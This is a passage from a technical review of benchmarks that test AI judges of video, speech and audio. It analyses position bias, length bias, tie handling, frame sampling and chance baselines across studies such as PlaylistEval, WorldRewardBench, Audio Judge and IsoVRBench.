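| Flex-Judge (8B) | 26.2 | 32.7 | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| Coin flips | 25.0 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Skywork-VL Reward (pointwise) | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 |

Among existing judges, GPT-5.2 scored highest at 62.9%, and Skywork-VL Reward was the best open one at 58.9%. Wei and colleagues' judges, VideoDRM and VideoGRM, reached 63.8% and 59.3%.

Wei and colleagues attribute the rise in scores with more votes to reduced position bias, but part of the rise comes from ties becoming less likely. For that reason alone, random guessing would gain 11.3 points between two votes and eight. GPT-5.2 gained 10.1 points over the same range.

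R1-Reward's 49.8% is therefore well above chance, although it looks like guessing when compared with the 50% baseline that Wei and colleagues quote. Flex-Judge, a judge trained only on text, stays within 1.5 points of chance at every number of votes.

The 50% baseline does apply to Skywork-VL Reward, because the model scores each response separately and gives the same verdict every time. MiMo-VL is marked wrong on every pair where its votes tie, so Skywork-VL Reward's 2.5-point lead over it is weak evidence of better judgment.

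The number of frames also varies here, from at most 16 per video for GPT-5.2 to as many as 240 for some open models. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on the long-video pairs (63.0%) as on the general ones (62.6%), even though 16 frames from an hour-long video are almost four minutes apart. This may be because the long-video questions concern things that stay in view for a long time, or because GPT-5.2 found mistakes in the written reasoning without needing the video.

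### Why one pass in one order misleads

Position bias matters most when the two answers are close. Suppose a judge sees the better answer as ahead by d on the Bradley–Terry scale, and also adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. It picks the better answer with probability σ(d + b) if that answer comes first and σ(d − b) if it comes second. With a bonus of 1, the results are:

| Perceived lead of the better answer | Correct when it comes first | Correct when it comes second | Average |
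|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 31% | 54% |

The order of the answers barely affects the verdict on the easy pair, but on the close pair it matters more than the judge's assessment of the answers. A developer who runs the judge once, with the better answer first, would see 77% accuracy from a judge that is barely better than chance. Running it in both orders reveals the order effect, because the verdicts will often conflict.

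For their main results, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order at random and ran each judge once. This gives a fair average over many pairs, which was 54% for close pairs like the one above. But individual verdicts remain unreliable, which is a problem for a developer who uses them to select answers or filter training data.

Wei and colleagues measure position bias as the absolute gap between how often a judge picks the first response and how often it picks the second, so a 60–40 split is a gap of 20 points. With eight votes, the gap was 20.1 points for GPT-5.2, 30.9 for R1-Reward, 40.1 for MiMo-VL and 45.6 for Flex-Judge.

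With two votes, the gaps were larger, at 24.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 43.3 for R1-Reward. Asking a judge more often shouldn't change its position bias, so the gap probably shrinks because of how it is calculated. If Wei and colleagues calculate it for each pair and then average, a judge that picked by flipping a fair coin would have a gap of 50 points with two votes and 27 with eight, despite having no position bias. In that case, the figures include ordinary inconsistency as well as position bias.

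### Newer models and much longer videos

The models in VideoRewardBench and VURB are no longer the latest. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested 17 judges, including several from July and August 2026, on 630 pairs of answers about seven collections of video, each about 100 hours long.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote questions that each require evidence from two separate segments. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer and four worse versions with increasingly serious visual errors, such as a wrong colour or gesture. Any two of the five versions can form a pair, and the gap between their ratings determines how hard the pair is to judge. Islam and Song kept only pairs that at least one of two weaker judges got wrong, and most of these have a rating gap of 1 or 2 on a five-point scale.

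No judge could take in 100 hours of video at once, so a search system picked the 64 thirty-second chunks that best matched the question. The judge received two frames from each chunk, along with the sound or a transcript. For comparison, the judges were also tested with 128 frames spaced evenly over the whole collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Frames found by search | Evenly spaced frames |
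|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 75.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | 73.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 59.5 | 54.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| VideoJudge-7B | 47.8 | 49.0 |

Human annotators agreed with the intended label on 93.0% of a sample of 152 pairs, and even the best judge scored well below that. With 630 pairs, each score has a sampling error of about plus or minus 3.5 points, which is too large to rank the top three with confidence. The last two judges in the table were fine-tuned to judge answers, one of them specifically for video, but they did no better than guessing. Both were trained on much shorter videos.

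Three judges got about 70% right with evenly spaced frames, which is surprisingly high because those frames are about 47 minutes apart and usually miss the relevant evidence. The judges may have picked up clues in the wording of the answers. Islam and Song screened for this, but they rejected a set of five answers only if two models both recovered the complete order from the text alone. A model can fail to do that and still rank many of the individual pairs correctly.

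Islam and Song inspected 100 pairs that their four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61, the search had not found the deciding evidence. In about 15, it found the right chunk, but neither of the two frames showed the deciding moment. Two frames in 30 seconds catch a half-second event only about one time in 30. About 16 were reasoning errors, and in about six a judge misread a frame that showed the answer. In most of these failures the judge lacked the evidence it needed, so better reasoning alone would not fix them.

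The order of the answers still affected the weaker judges. When Islam and Song swapped the two answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the open model Gemma 4 26B changed which one they preferred on roughly half of the pairs. A judge that changes its preference is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. Gemma's overall score of 59.7% therefore implies about 69% accuracy on the pairs where it chose the same answer both times. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max were largely consistent.

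### Pairwise and pointwise judging of generated videos

The benchmarks described so far test text answers. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated video clips plausibly continue a starting image. For example, if an apple drops from a branch, a clip that shows it rising is implausible, however realistic the clip looks. The paper also includes WorldRewardBench, which tests judges on 5,969 pairs of clips from 11 generators.

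Fifteen trained annotators rated the clips from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal, with at least two annotators per clip. Reasoning counts for 40% of the total and the other two for 30% each. The clip with the higher total wins the pair, and a difference below 0.1 is a tie. Wu and colleagues kept every pair with a difference of up to 1.5 points and discarded most of those above 2. As a result, 78% of the final pairs differ by 1.5 points or less.

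Each judge was tested both pairwise and pointwise. In the pairwise test, it compared two videos and could declare a tie. In the pointwise test, it rated each video on the annotators' three criteria, and the totals determined the winner. The table shows the percentage agreement with the human labels, including ties.

| Judge | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with extended reasoning | 67.7 | 57.9 |
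| Qwen3.5-9B, with extended reasoning | 67.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without extended reasoning | 66.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.4 | 55.8 |

Every model except Gemini 3.1 Flash did better with pairwise judging than with pointwise judging. GPT-5.4's two scores are not directly comparable because its pointwise score covers only 846 pairs.

About half of the advantage of pairwise over pointwise judging may come from how ties are treated. When ties are left out, Qwen3.5-27B with extended reasoning scores 73.1% with pairwise judging and 67.6% with pointwise, a lead of about 5 points instead of about 10. Ties can also change the ranking of judges. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test that uses edited clips, VisionReward ranks seventh if ties count as wrong and second if they are left out.

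WorldRewardBench also gives direct evidence that close pairs are harder to judge. The pairwise judge agreed with the annotators on 89.1% of pairs whose total human scores differed by more than 1.5 points, but on only 47.5% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less. The judge could also call a tie, and the closest pairs include all the human ties, so 47.5% isn't necessarily below chance. Some of the drop probably comes from less reliable labels on close pairs, where a small change in one annotator's rating can reverse the winner.

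Wu and colleagues recommend pairwise judging for close candidates. The pairwise judge was more accurate overall, but they break down results by score difference only for that judge, so it is unclear whether its advantage holds on the closest pairs.

Frame sampling also affected the ranking of generators. Annotators could replay the full clips, and their preferences put Seedance 2.0 first and two versions of Sora 2, with 8- and 12-second clips, fifth and sixth. The pairwise judge received eight frames per clip and put the two Sora versions first and second, with Seedance third. Wu and colleagues argue that eight frames from a longer clip show more separate events, which the judge wrongly treats as better reasoning, and that the judge doesn't detect the smoother motion that people preferred in Seedance's clips.

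Sampling more frames did not improve agreement overall. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B four frames per second (about 20 for a five-second clip) instead of about 10 per clip, its pairwise agreement fell from 67.7% to 66.9%.

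## Benchmark results on speech, sound and combined audio and video

Suppose someone tells a voice assistant that their dog has died, and two systems both reply, "I'm so sorry to hear that," one warmly and the other flatly. Most listeners would prefer the warm reply, but the transcripts are identical, so a judge that only reads transcripts has to guess or call a tie. If the user had asked when the last train leaves and the replies gave different times, a transcript would be enough.

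An audio judge may have to detect paralinguistic cues (what a voice conveys beyond its words, such as emotion, emphasis and pace) as well as the words. It may also have to assess recording quality, including noise, distortion and the robotic artefacts of synthetic speech. In other recordings, it may have to recognise a sound event, such as breaking glass. In conversations, it may also need to assess turn-taking, such as whether one speaker interrupts another or pauses too long before replying. When there is video, it may need to check timing, for example whether a bang coincides with a door shutting.

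### What audio models judge well and badly

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, prompted general-purpose audio models to compare pairs of recordings, without training them for the task. Their main judge, the December 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, was tested on six tasks, with 187 pairs for speaking rate and 200 for each of the others. The table gives its percentage accuracy on each task, where random guessing would score 50%.

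| Task | Basic prompt | Improved prompt | Two human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two recordings pronounce a word the same way? | 46.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Which recording has faster speech? | 46.9 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Which synthetic English speech sounds better? | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Which noisy Mandarin recording sounds better? | 70.5 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
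| Which synthetic Thai speech has better pronunciation? | 65.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 |

With the basic prompt, the judge did no better than guessing on pronunciation and speaking rate, but did fairly well on speech quality. The improved prompt joins the two clips into one recording and adds four solved examples, also joined together. It helped most with pronunciation. Manakul and colleagues chose this prompt after comparing many on the same pairs, so its smaller gains may be partly luck.

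The judge matched people on English speech quality, but these pairs were not especially close. Manakul and colleagues used only pairs whose average listener ratings differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. MOSANET+, a specialised model trained on listener ratings, beat the two annotators, getting 85.0% of the same pairs right. A trained model can predict these labels better than one person can because they are averages over many listeners. On Thai, which was further from its training data, MOSANET+ scored 62.5%, about the same as GPT-4o-Audio.

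Pairwise judging was much more accurate than pointwise judging for speech quality. When GPT-4o-Audio rated each clip alone from 1 to 5, its accuracy in identifying the better English clip was 52.8%, compared with 70.5% when it was given both clips. For Mandarin, the figures were 46.5% and 70.5%. Equal ratings earned half a point, so giving every clip the same rating would have scored 50%.

Judging the words of a spoken answer is easier for these models. Manakul and colleagues took 7,800 comparisons of written chatbot answers, had a speech synthesiser read the answers aloud, and kept the original human labels. Two models were almost as accurate when they heard the answers as when they read them. GPT-4o-Audio matched 55.6% of the labels from audio and 57.3% from text, and an April 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 56.1% and 56.8%. Ties were allowed, so guessing among the three verdicts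 would match a third of the labels.

A judge can get many pairs wrong and still rank systems well. GPT-4o-Audio's verdicts on the spoken answers ranked the chatbots in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Errors that don't favour any particular chatbot largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but not when a developer uses a single verdict to choose between two answers.

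### Preferences for longer answers and for one position

To test for length bias, Manakul and colleagues took pairs of spoken answers that people had rated equally good and kept those where one transcript was at least five tokens longer. Every model they tested chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. The researchers had instructed the models to ignore length but also to call ties "sparingly", which pushed the models to pick a winner.

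Manakul and colleagues argue that this bias mainly affects pairs of similar quality, which is why it hardly changes the ranking of systems. They measured it only on the pairs rated equal, about a fifth of the total, so they are inferring that it is weaker elsewhere, though the inference is plausible. A judge that adds 0.5 to the longer answer's score on the Bradley–Terry scale would choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. But if the shorter answer were better by 4 points, the same judge would still choose the shorter one 97% of the time.

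The human labels in this test came from people who read the answers. Listeners might mind a long answer more, because they can't skim it. For *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected spoken replies from ten speech systems and from human speakers in multi-turn conversations, then had human listeners and three AI judges compare them in pairs.

| Judge | Chose the longer reply | 95% interval | Chose the reply in the top position |
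|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% | 48.5% |

Du and colleagues conclude that AI judges overvalue length more than people do, but their figures don't support this for every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer replies less than people did, and GPT-4o Realtime favoured them about as much. Qwen-Omni-Turbo favoured them most, but its interval overlaps with the human one.

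A preference for longer replies isn't necessarily a mistake either. Du and colleagues found that very short replies scored badly, so some of the longer ones were probably better. The test on equally rated answers largely avoids this problem, but it includes no human listeners for comparison.

The order of the replies had a small effect in MTalk-Bench, where only Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the reply placed at the top was statistically significant. Order mattered more in some of Manakul and colleagues' tests, where the judge heard each pair in both orders. When comparing the words of spoken answers, GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.8% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 87.4%. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did so on only 76.6% and usually favoured the first answer on the rest.

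Position bias was much larger for speaking rate. On 49.2% of pairs, GPT-4o-Audio chose the second recording as faster in both orders, so position alone determined its verdict. On synthetic English speech, it tended to favour the first clip instead. A correction that always favours the first clip would therefore help with speaking rate but do harm on synthetic speech.

Position bias on the English clips also grew as their listener ratings got closer, as expected if the judge gives one position a fixed bonus. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that their AI judges agreed well with people when one speech system was much better than the other, but much less when the two were close.

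### Recognising when neither recording is better

*PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can detect specific qualities of a voice, using 5,175 pairs of recordings of human speech. For each pair, the judge decides which recording better fits an instruction specifying a speaking style (such as whispering), a speaking rate, stress on a particular word, an age group or a gender.

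The correct verdict is a tie in 2,415 pairs. In the ties for style, age and gender, either both recordings fit the instruction or neither does. In the ties for emphasis, neither recording stresses the requested word. Speaking rate has no ties.

The table gives percentage accuracy on pairs where one recording is better and on ties. Six people judged a sample of 50 pairs per attribute. SpeechJudge-7B is a model fine-tuned to compare the naturalness of speech.

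| Attribute | People: one better | People: tie | Gemini 2.5 Flash: one better | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tie | SpeechJudge-7B: one better | SpeechJudge-7B: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86.0 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 18.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Emphasis | 95.3 | 76.0 | 82.3 | 19.3 | 63.0 | 4.7 |
| Age | 66.7 | 38.7 | 77.5 | 35.5 | 47.7 | 3.9 |
| Gender | 86.0 | 75.3 | 84.9 | 43.4 | 58.2 | 1.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged style and gender about as accurately as people when one recording was better, and it judged age more accurately than they did. But on style it recognised fewer than 20% of ties, while people recognised 85%. For example, if the instruction asks for a whisper and neither speaker whispers, the model tends to pick one anyway. It may be choosing the softer voice, but most listeners call such pairs a tie.

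SpeechJudge-7B almost never rated a pair as a tie, so it was in effect choosing between two recordings, and its 63.4% on style should be compared with a chance level of 50%, not 33%. Its training on naturalness may explain why it scored no higher, because judging naturalness is different from judging whether a voice sounds old or stresses the right word.

Averaged over the five attributes, people scored 79.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 61.5%, Kimi-Audio-7B 50.2%, GPT-4o Audio 46.4%, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 44.0% and SpeechJudge-7B 33.8%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged far fewer pairs to be ties than listeners did when it compared spoken translations in *SpeechCritic*.

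The speaking-rate results show how much accuracy depends on the pairs being compared. GPT-4o Audio judged speaking rate correctly 77.6% of the time in Jeon and colleagues' test, but only at about chance in Manakul and colleagues' test. People also did better in Jeon and colleagues' test, at 91.0% against 77.8%. Manakul and colleagues took their pairs from one speaker's ordinary reading, whereas Jeon and colleagues paired recordings of the same sentence that had different rate labels, so their differences in pace were probably larger and easier to compare.

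Jeon and colleagues tested every pair in both orders. SpeechJudge-7B's accuracy was on average 29.4 points higher when the better recording came second. This average understates the effect of order because it includes ties, where neither recording is better. Ties make up about half of the pairs on four of the five attributes, so the gap on the remaining pairs is probably 50 points or more.

SpeechJudge-7B showed this bias even though each of its verdicts was a majority vote over ten runs. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had the opposite bias, favouring the first recording on all five attributes. Jeon and colleagues also tried joining the two clips into one recording, as in the improved prompt above, and found no substantial difference in accuracy.

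### When both speakers use the same words

Jeon and colleagues also compared pairs in which both speakers say the same words with pairs in which they say different words. In judging style, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 83.8% of the same-word pairs and 36.6% of the different-word pairs. People were right on about 86% of each. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the judges rely heavily on wording when they assess style.

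Ties may explain much of this drop, because judges generally do badly on ties, and ties are rarer among the style pairs with the same words. The reported accuracies imply that 360 of the 1,440 style pairs have the same words. Kimi-Audio-7B got 83.6% of these right, or about 301, but it recognised only about 77 of the 720 ties among all the style pairs. If half of the 360 pairs had been ties, it could have got at most 180 + 77 = 257 right, so fewer than half must be ties. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of ties.

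The result for identical words is still useful because those pairs of recordings resemble the two replies about the dog. Transcripts can't distinguish such pairs, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose correctly, so it can detect at least some differences in style. Those recordings have distinct style labels, such as whispering or confusion, so a pair in which one voice is only slightly warmer would be harder to judge.

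Emphasis gave the opposite result. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 43.5% with the same words and 56.4% with different words. Jeon and colleagues suggest that different sentences differ more broadly in rhythm and intonation, whereas with identical sentences the judge has to detect stress on a single word. The mix of ties may affect this comparison too.

### Two benchmarks called Omni-RewardBench

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name Omni-RewardBench, and both test the same judges on sound and on pictures. The one from Jin and colleagues' *Omni-Reward* paper (ICLR 2026) has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. Each pair has a written criterion, such as whether an answer describes the sound in detail, and a label showing which candidate better meets it.

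Six of the general-purpose models that Jin and colleagues tested accept both video and audio. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, excluding pairs that people judged to be ties, so random guessing would score 50%. The GPT-4o row uses GPT-4o-Audio-Preview for audio. The last row gives the average of the six models.

| Judge | Text answers about video | Text answers about audio | Generated video | Generated audio |
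|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1 | 71.0 | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.3 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.2 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 50.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 71.6 | 69.8 | 61.2 | 54.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 74.7 | 63.5 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| Average | 75.8 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 52.6 |

On average, these judges did 9.5 points worse on answers about audio than on answers about video, and 13.3 points worse on generated audio than on generated video. The gap varied a lot between judges. MiniCPM-o 2.6 did only 1.8 points worse on answers about audio, and Phi-4-Multimodal did slightly better on generated audio than on generated video.

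On generated audio, most of the six judges scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that Jin and colleagues trained reached 66.4% on the same pairs, so better results are possible. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 40.7%, which is too far below 50% to be chance. It may have consistently favoured a quality that the annotators disliked, or often failed to name a winner.

Part of the gap may arise because the audio pairs are closer in quality, rather than because the judges are worse at evaluating audio. One generator, Tango, made all the generated audio, while the videos came from eight generators. Two clips from the same generator are more likely to be similar in quality. The text answers about audio came from two models, and those about video came from four. Jin and colleagues don't report how far apart the candidates are in quality, so the size of this effect is unknown.

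*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents the other benchmark, which has 1,375 triplets of a question, a better answer and a worse one. Every question comes with sound and either an image or a video. For example, one question asks which of four pictured instruments matches a recording.

Eight models wrote answers to each question, and a panel of eight models, some of which had also written answers, scored them. Chan and colleagues dropped answers whose scores varied too much, then paired the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked one. Human reviewers kept only pairs with a clear winner. This selection makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the benchmark a weak test of how well models judge close pairs.

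Chan and colleagues also ran their judges with the sound or the picture removed. The pairs stayed the same, so differences in how close they were can't explain the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over both orders of the answers.

| Judge | Sound and picture | Picture only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 |
| Qwen-Omni-7B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
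| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen-Omni-3B | 70.7 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.8 |

All five judges did worse with sound alone than with the picture alone, by 0.5 to 8.9 points. The average gap was 3.9 points, less than half the gap for text answers in Jin and colleagues' benchmark. Audio therefore lags in both tests, but the size of the gap depends on the judge and the pairs. Some questions in this second test may depend more on the picture than on the sound, which may also contribute to the gap.

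The judges scored only 1.1 to 3.1 points lower without the sound, although the questions are meant to require both sound and picture. The judges may be making little use of the sound, or the worse answers may be bad enough to recognise without it. Some of the worse answers say that the question can't be answered.

Chan and colleagues describe several kinds of errors by judges but do not count how common each one is. On the question about instruments, the recording was a drum beat, but Qwen-Omni-7B preferred an answer that chose the French horn. On a question about whether the water in a clip made a sound, the same judge ignored the audible splashing and preferred an answer based on the still water in the picture.

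Gemini 2.5 Flash made a different kind of mistake with a clip of a man and a puppy on a beach. It correctly identified a woman's voice, but concluded that sound and picture didn't match because no woman was visible, although she could have been behind the camera. The benchmark has 209 questions on whether sound and picture correspond, but the accuracies above combine all questions and don't measure how well judges detect a mismatch in timing.

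Some judges did well without receiving the audio. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.3% with the picture alone, 81.9% with the picture and written descriptions of the sound by Qwen2-Audio, and 83.1% when the descriptions came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last figure is almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's score when it received the sound itself.

Written descriptions can also help with judging voices, if they record the right details. In MTalk-Bench, when AI judges listened to raw audio and ranked speech systems on non-verbal cues, their rankings had almost no correlation with human rankings. When Du and colleagues gave the judges transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]", the correlation often exceeded 0.85. A note such as "warmly" would likewise be enough to choose between the two replies about the dog, but a person or another model would first have to hear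 the warmth and write it down.

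## Experiments that alter the clip or hide it from the judge

A judge's accuracy doesn't show what its verdicts depend on. A judge that picks the right answer about the window and the lamp may have used the order of events in the clip, or it may favour that wording whatever the clip shows. To find out, researchers can re-edit the clip so that the woman switches off the lamp first, keep both answers unchanged, and run the judge again. A judge that uses the order of events should change its verdict. Researchers can also remove the clip. If accuracy barely drops, the judge can do nearly as well from the text of the answers alone.

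*From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) reports such a test on judges that score written claims about the order of events. Shuffling the frames moved the ability of judges trained on this task to tell true claims from false ones towards chance, and reversing the frames moved it below chance. A judge that uses order should fall below chance on reversed clips, because the labels still describe the original clip.

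*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that shuffling the frames doesn't always remove the answer. In the example, one frame with the window closed and the lamp still on is enough to tell the order of events, wherever shuffling puts it.

An unchanged verdict is also ambiguous, because the judge may not have detected the edit. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) studied this problem with nine image judges. It measured how often a verdict changed after an edit that reversed the correct answer, minus how often it changed after a harmless re-encoding of the image. It also tested whether the judge preferred correct reasoning about the unedited image to a version with one visual error. On 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision scored zero on the edits but passed the second test every time, which would be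 very unlikely if it ignored the images.

### Edited videos

*IsoVRBench* tests judges of generated video on 8,000 pairs, each containing a clip from a strong generator and a version deliberately made worse by one of eight edits. There are 1,000 pairs for each edit, and the edit determines the label.

To test sensitivity to order, the researchers cut the clip into six segments and reordered them so that none stayed in its original position. They used the clips with the most motion because a change of order is easiest to see in those. They also made the motion stutter by keeping only 8 to 12 frames and holding each one until the next. To test fit to the prompt, they changed or removed one detail in the prompt, generated a new clip from the same random seed, and had the judges score both clips against the original prompt. To test overall quality, they had a weaker generator make a clip from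 the same prompt.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the eleven judges, with ties counted as wrong. People rated 45 pairs per edit and could also declare a tie.

| Judge | Shuffled order | Held frames | Edited attribute | Weaker generator (5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 71.6 | 74.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1 | 60.8 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
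| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6 | 54.3 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| PickScore | 45.0 | 54.2 | 78.0 | 89.6 |
| VisionReward | 27.7 | 31.7 | 66.2 | 86.3 |
| People | 100 | 93 | 98 | 98 |

All six judges did 17 to 59 points worse on shuffled order than on the weaker generator. PickScore scores each frame separately, so it can't detect the order of frames, yet it had the highest average of all eleven judges on the three edits that substitute a weaker generator. So a judge can be good at recognising the better generator and still be unable to tell whether events happen in a sensible order.

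Ties account for most of the gap between VisionReward's 27.7% and chance. VisionReward often gives two clips the same score, and its results imply that it did so on about 42% of the shuffled pairs. When it did prefer one clip, it was right 47.4% of the time. It therefore ranks much higher when ties are left out, while PickScore, which rarely ties, drops from second to fifth among the nine reward models.

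Counting ties as wrong penalises a judge as heavily for detecting no difference as for choosing the worse clip, while leaving ties out rewards a judge for avoiding hard pairs. If each tie earned half credit, as a random pick would on average, VisionReward would score about 48% on shuffled order. The ranking depends on the rule, but reward models are weak on temporal order under any of them, and the best one gets about 61% whether ties count or not.

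Increasing the number of frames from four to the most that each judge accepts raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points on held frames but only 1.5 points on shuffled order. VideoReward was an exception, gaining 16.9 points on shuffled order to reach 66.1%.

The sampled frames seem to contain enough information to detect the shuffling. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter reward model on pairs with the same eight edits, using two frames per second, and it judged 84.9% of the shuffled pairs correctly on new prompts. It may have learned to detect the abrupt cuts that shuffling creates instead of following the events, so it might still miss events that happen out of order in a smooth clip.

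### Same words in a different voice

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested eleven audio models on items that each contain two recordings of the same words and a suitable reply to each recording. For example, a user might tell a voice assistant, "My sister is coming to stay for a month," once with delight and once with dread. A suitable reply to one would be wrong for the other.

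In their pairwise test, the judge receives one recording and both replies, and picks the reply that suits the recording. In their matching test, it receives both recordings and both replies, and matches each reply to its recording. Guessing scores 50% on either test.

Miller and colleagues tested judges on single utterances and longer conversations. In the conversations, the user becomes frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply addresses whatever went wrong there. The table gives percentage accuracy when the judge was prompted to attend to the user's emotion or to where it changed. The human figures are medians across annotators, who took only the pairwise test.

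| Judge | Utterance: pairwise | Utterance: matching | Conversation: pairwise | Conversation: matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| People | 63.0 | – | 90.0 | – |

The conversations are clearer evidence against the judges than the single utterances are, because people usually got the conversations right, while no judge exceeded 54.5% in the pairwise test. On single utterances, the median person did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the voices or replies may have been ambiguous.

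The Gemini models did much better at matching, especially on single utterances. Miller and colleagues conclude that these models can tell the recordings apart but often fail to use the difference when they receive only one. A fixed preference for one reply could also contribute to the gap. A judge that always prefers the same reply gets one of the two recordings wrong in the pairwise test, but the preference cancels out in the matching test because the judge has to assign both replies.

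To check for this, the researchers had another AI model rate the replies, and they concluded that the two replies in each item were balanced. But the median difference within a pair was one point on a five-point scale for both relevance and naturalness, so judges could still favour one reply regardless of the voice.

Miller and colleagues helped locate the failures by separately asking each judge to identify the emotion and to choose a reply when the prompt stated the emotion in writing. On single utterances, Gemini 3 Pro failed the pairwise test on 26% of the items where it had passed both of these tests. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion. Improving emotion recognition might therefore help GPT-4o more than Gemini 3 Pro, although their pairwise scores were only about 12 points apart.

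The user recordings were synthetic, but replacing them with human speech gave each model a very similar pattern of successes and failures.

### Louder, wordier and happier speech

The opposite test is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict stays the same. Huo, Mehta and colleagues did this in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) with six judges of speech quality, including SpeechJudge, UniSRM and two Gemini models. Five of the six could compare clips in pairs.

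For loudness, the researchers took 80 synthetic utterances and changed only the volume. For wordiness, they made 149 pairs in which the same synthetic voice read a sentence and a simplified version with the same meaning. For emotion, they used recordings of ten speakers, each reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, and equalised the volume.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judges and a group of 15 listeners preferred the changed clip. Ties count as half, so 50% means no preference. The judges' figures are averages over both orders in which the clips were presented.

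| Changed clip, compared with the original | Average of five judges | Range across judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8 | 54.1–61.6 | 61.2 |
| Wordier sentence with the same meaning | 70.7 | 57.0–84.6 | 54.7 |
| Happy instead of neutral voice | 53.1 | 47.0–59.8 | 40.7 |
| Sad instead of neutral voice | 40.3 | 32.8–55.5 | 21.7 |

All five judges favoured the louder clip, but so did the listeners, so a judge that accurately predicts human preferences would too. Favouring loudness is still a shortcut if the purpose is to measure the quality of a synthetic voice, because turning up the volume doesn't improve the voice. A developer who trains a speech generator against such a judge may get speech that is louder but no better.

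The gap between judges and listeners was largest for wordiness, and extra duration doesn't explain it. When Huo and colleagues padded the shorter clip with silence to match the longer one, the judges preferred the padded version to the unpadded one only 41% of the time. Repeating the shorter sentence instead raised that only to 46%. But the judges chose the wordier clip over a padded clip of equal duration 70% of the time. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely lowered its preference for the wordier clip, from 70.1% to 69.5%.

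The listener figures are less certain because they come from only 12 to 18 pairs per row. For wordiness, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 63%, which is still below the judges' average.

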